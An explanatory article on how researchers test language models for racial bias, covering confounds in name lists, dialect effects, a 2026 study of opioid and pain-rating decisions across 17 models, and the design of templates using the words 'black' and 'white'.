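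More distinctive names are easier to recognise but often signal other things besides race. One of the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used has Yitzchok and Tzipora among its white names and Mamadou and Fatou among its black ones. Replacing Fatou with Tzipora changes the person's likely religion and family origins as well as race.

Names also suggest social class. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked language models what they associated with the names in its test. One model rated 93% of the black names as lower status and another rated none, but no model rated a white name as lower status. To separate race from class, a tester would need black and white names that a model associates with the same status.

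In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), six models chose between pairs of first names to complete sentences. Across 300,000 answers, gender had the largest effect on their choices, followed by age, popularity and race.

Tests that vary names or labels don't show how a model treats people who write in a dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models in the study rated texts in African American English as less professional than texts in standard English. The effect of dialect was much more consistent than the effect of names. But changing the dialect also changes the text being rated, so some of the difference may be a reaction to informal language.

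### Labels and names in a 2026 medical test

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used both labels and names to test 17 models, some with several settings. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released in October 2026. They did not include the strongest models available at the time.

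The main test used 50 cases written by a clinician, each describing a patient in pain. The researchers made versions of each case for men and women of four races, indicating the group either with a label such as "a 62-year-old Black woman" or with a first name from a list of ten per group. They asked the models whether to offer an opioid and at what dose, and had them rate the pain from 0 to 10. They then compared every version with the one about a White man.

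After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the study's 1,386 differences was statistically significant. The largest difference in pain ratings on the 50 cases was 0.17 points. The results for opioids were less precise. In 9 of 238 comparisons, the researchers could not rule out a difference of 10 percentage points or more in how often the model offered an opioid.

With a weaker correction that treated each model and outcome separately, six differences remained. All six appeared when a label stated the patient's race, and all favoured black patients. For example, DeepSeek's model offered opioids to black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men when its reasoning mode was on. As in the Claude study, the comparison was always with a patient explicitly described as White, so the unusual label might have contributed. But it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because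 DeepSeek also rated black men's pain about 0.14 points higher when only names indicated race, although that difference was not significant after correction.

A smaller test in the same study shows why one name per group is not enough. Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all the other groups slightly higher than that of white men, who were represented by two names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The average difference was 0.133 points when compared with Greg Baker but only 0.010 with Todd Walsh. A tester who had used only Greg Baker might have mistaken the effect of one name for an effect of race.

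### What a test loses without "black" and "white"

A test that drops "black" and "white" without replacing them leaves out the most common English terms for two of the largest racial groups in the United States. Meta's figures for Llama 2 also leave out these terms.

Tests that replace ambiguous words with clearer terms still miss some errors. A toxicity classifier might accept "I am an African American woman" but flag "I am a Black woman", and a test that used only the first sentence would miss the error. Such a test also cannot detect when a classifier mistakes a colour for a race. The separate race and colour sentences that researchers wrote for BERT can reveal both kinds of error.

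Templates keep the words too, but usually only in simple descriptions of a person, and seldom in phrases such as "the black vote" or the kinds of argument in which people mention race online. A tester can make templates more realistic by building them from real sentences that human labellers have confirmed are about people. "The black driver was stopped" then becomes "The ___ driver was stopped". The tester should choose similar numbers of sentences that originally said "black" and "white". Otherwise most of the templates will come from situations where someone thought it worth mentioning that a person was black.
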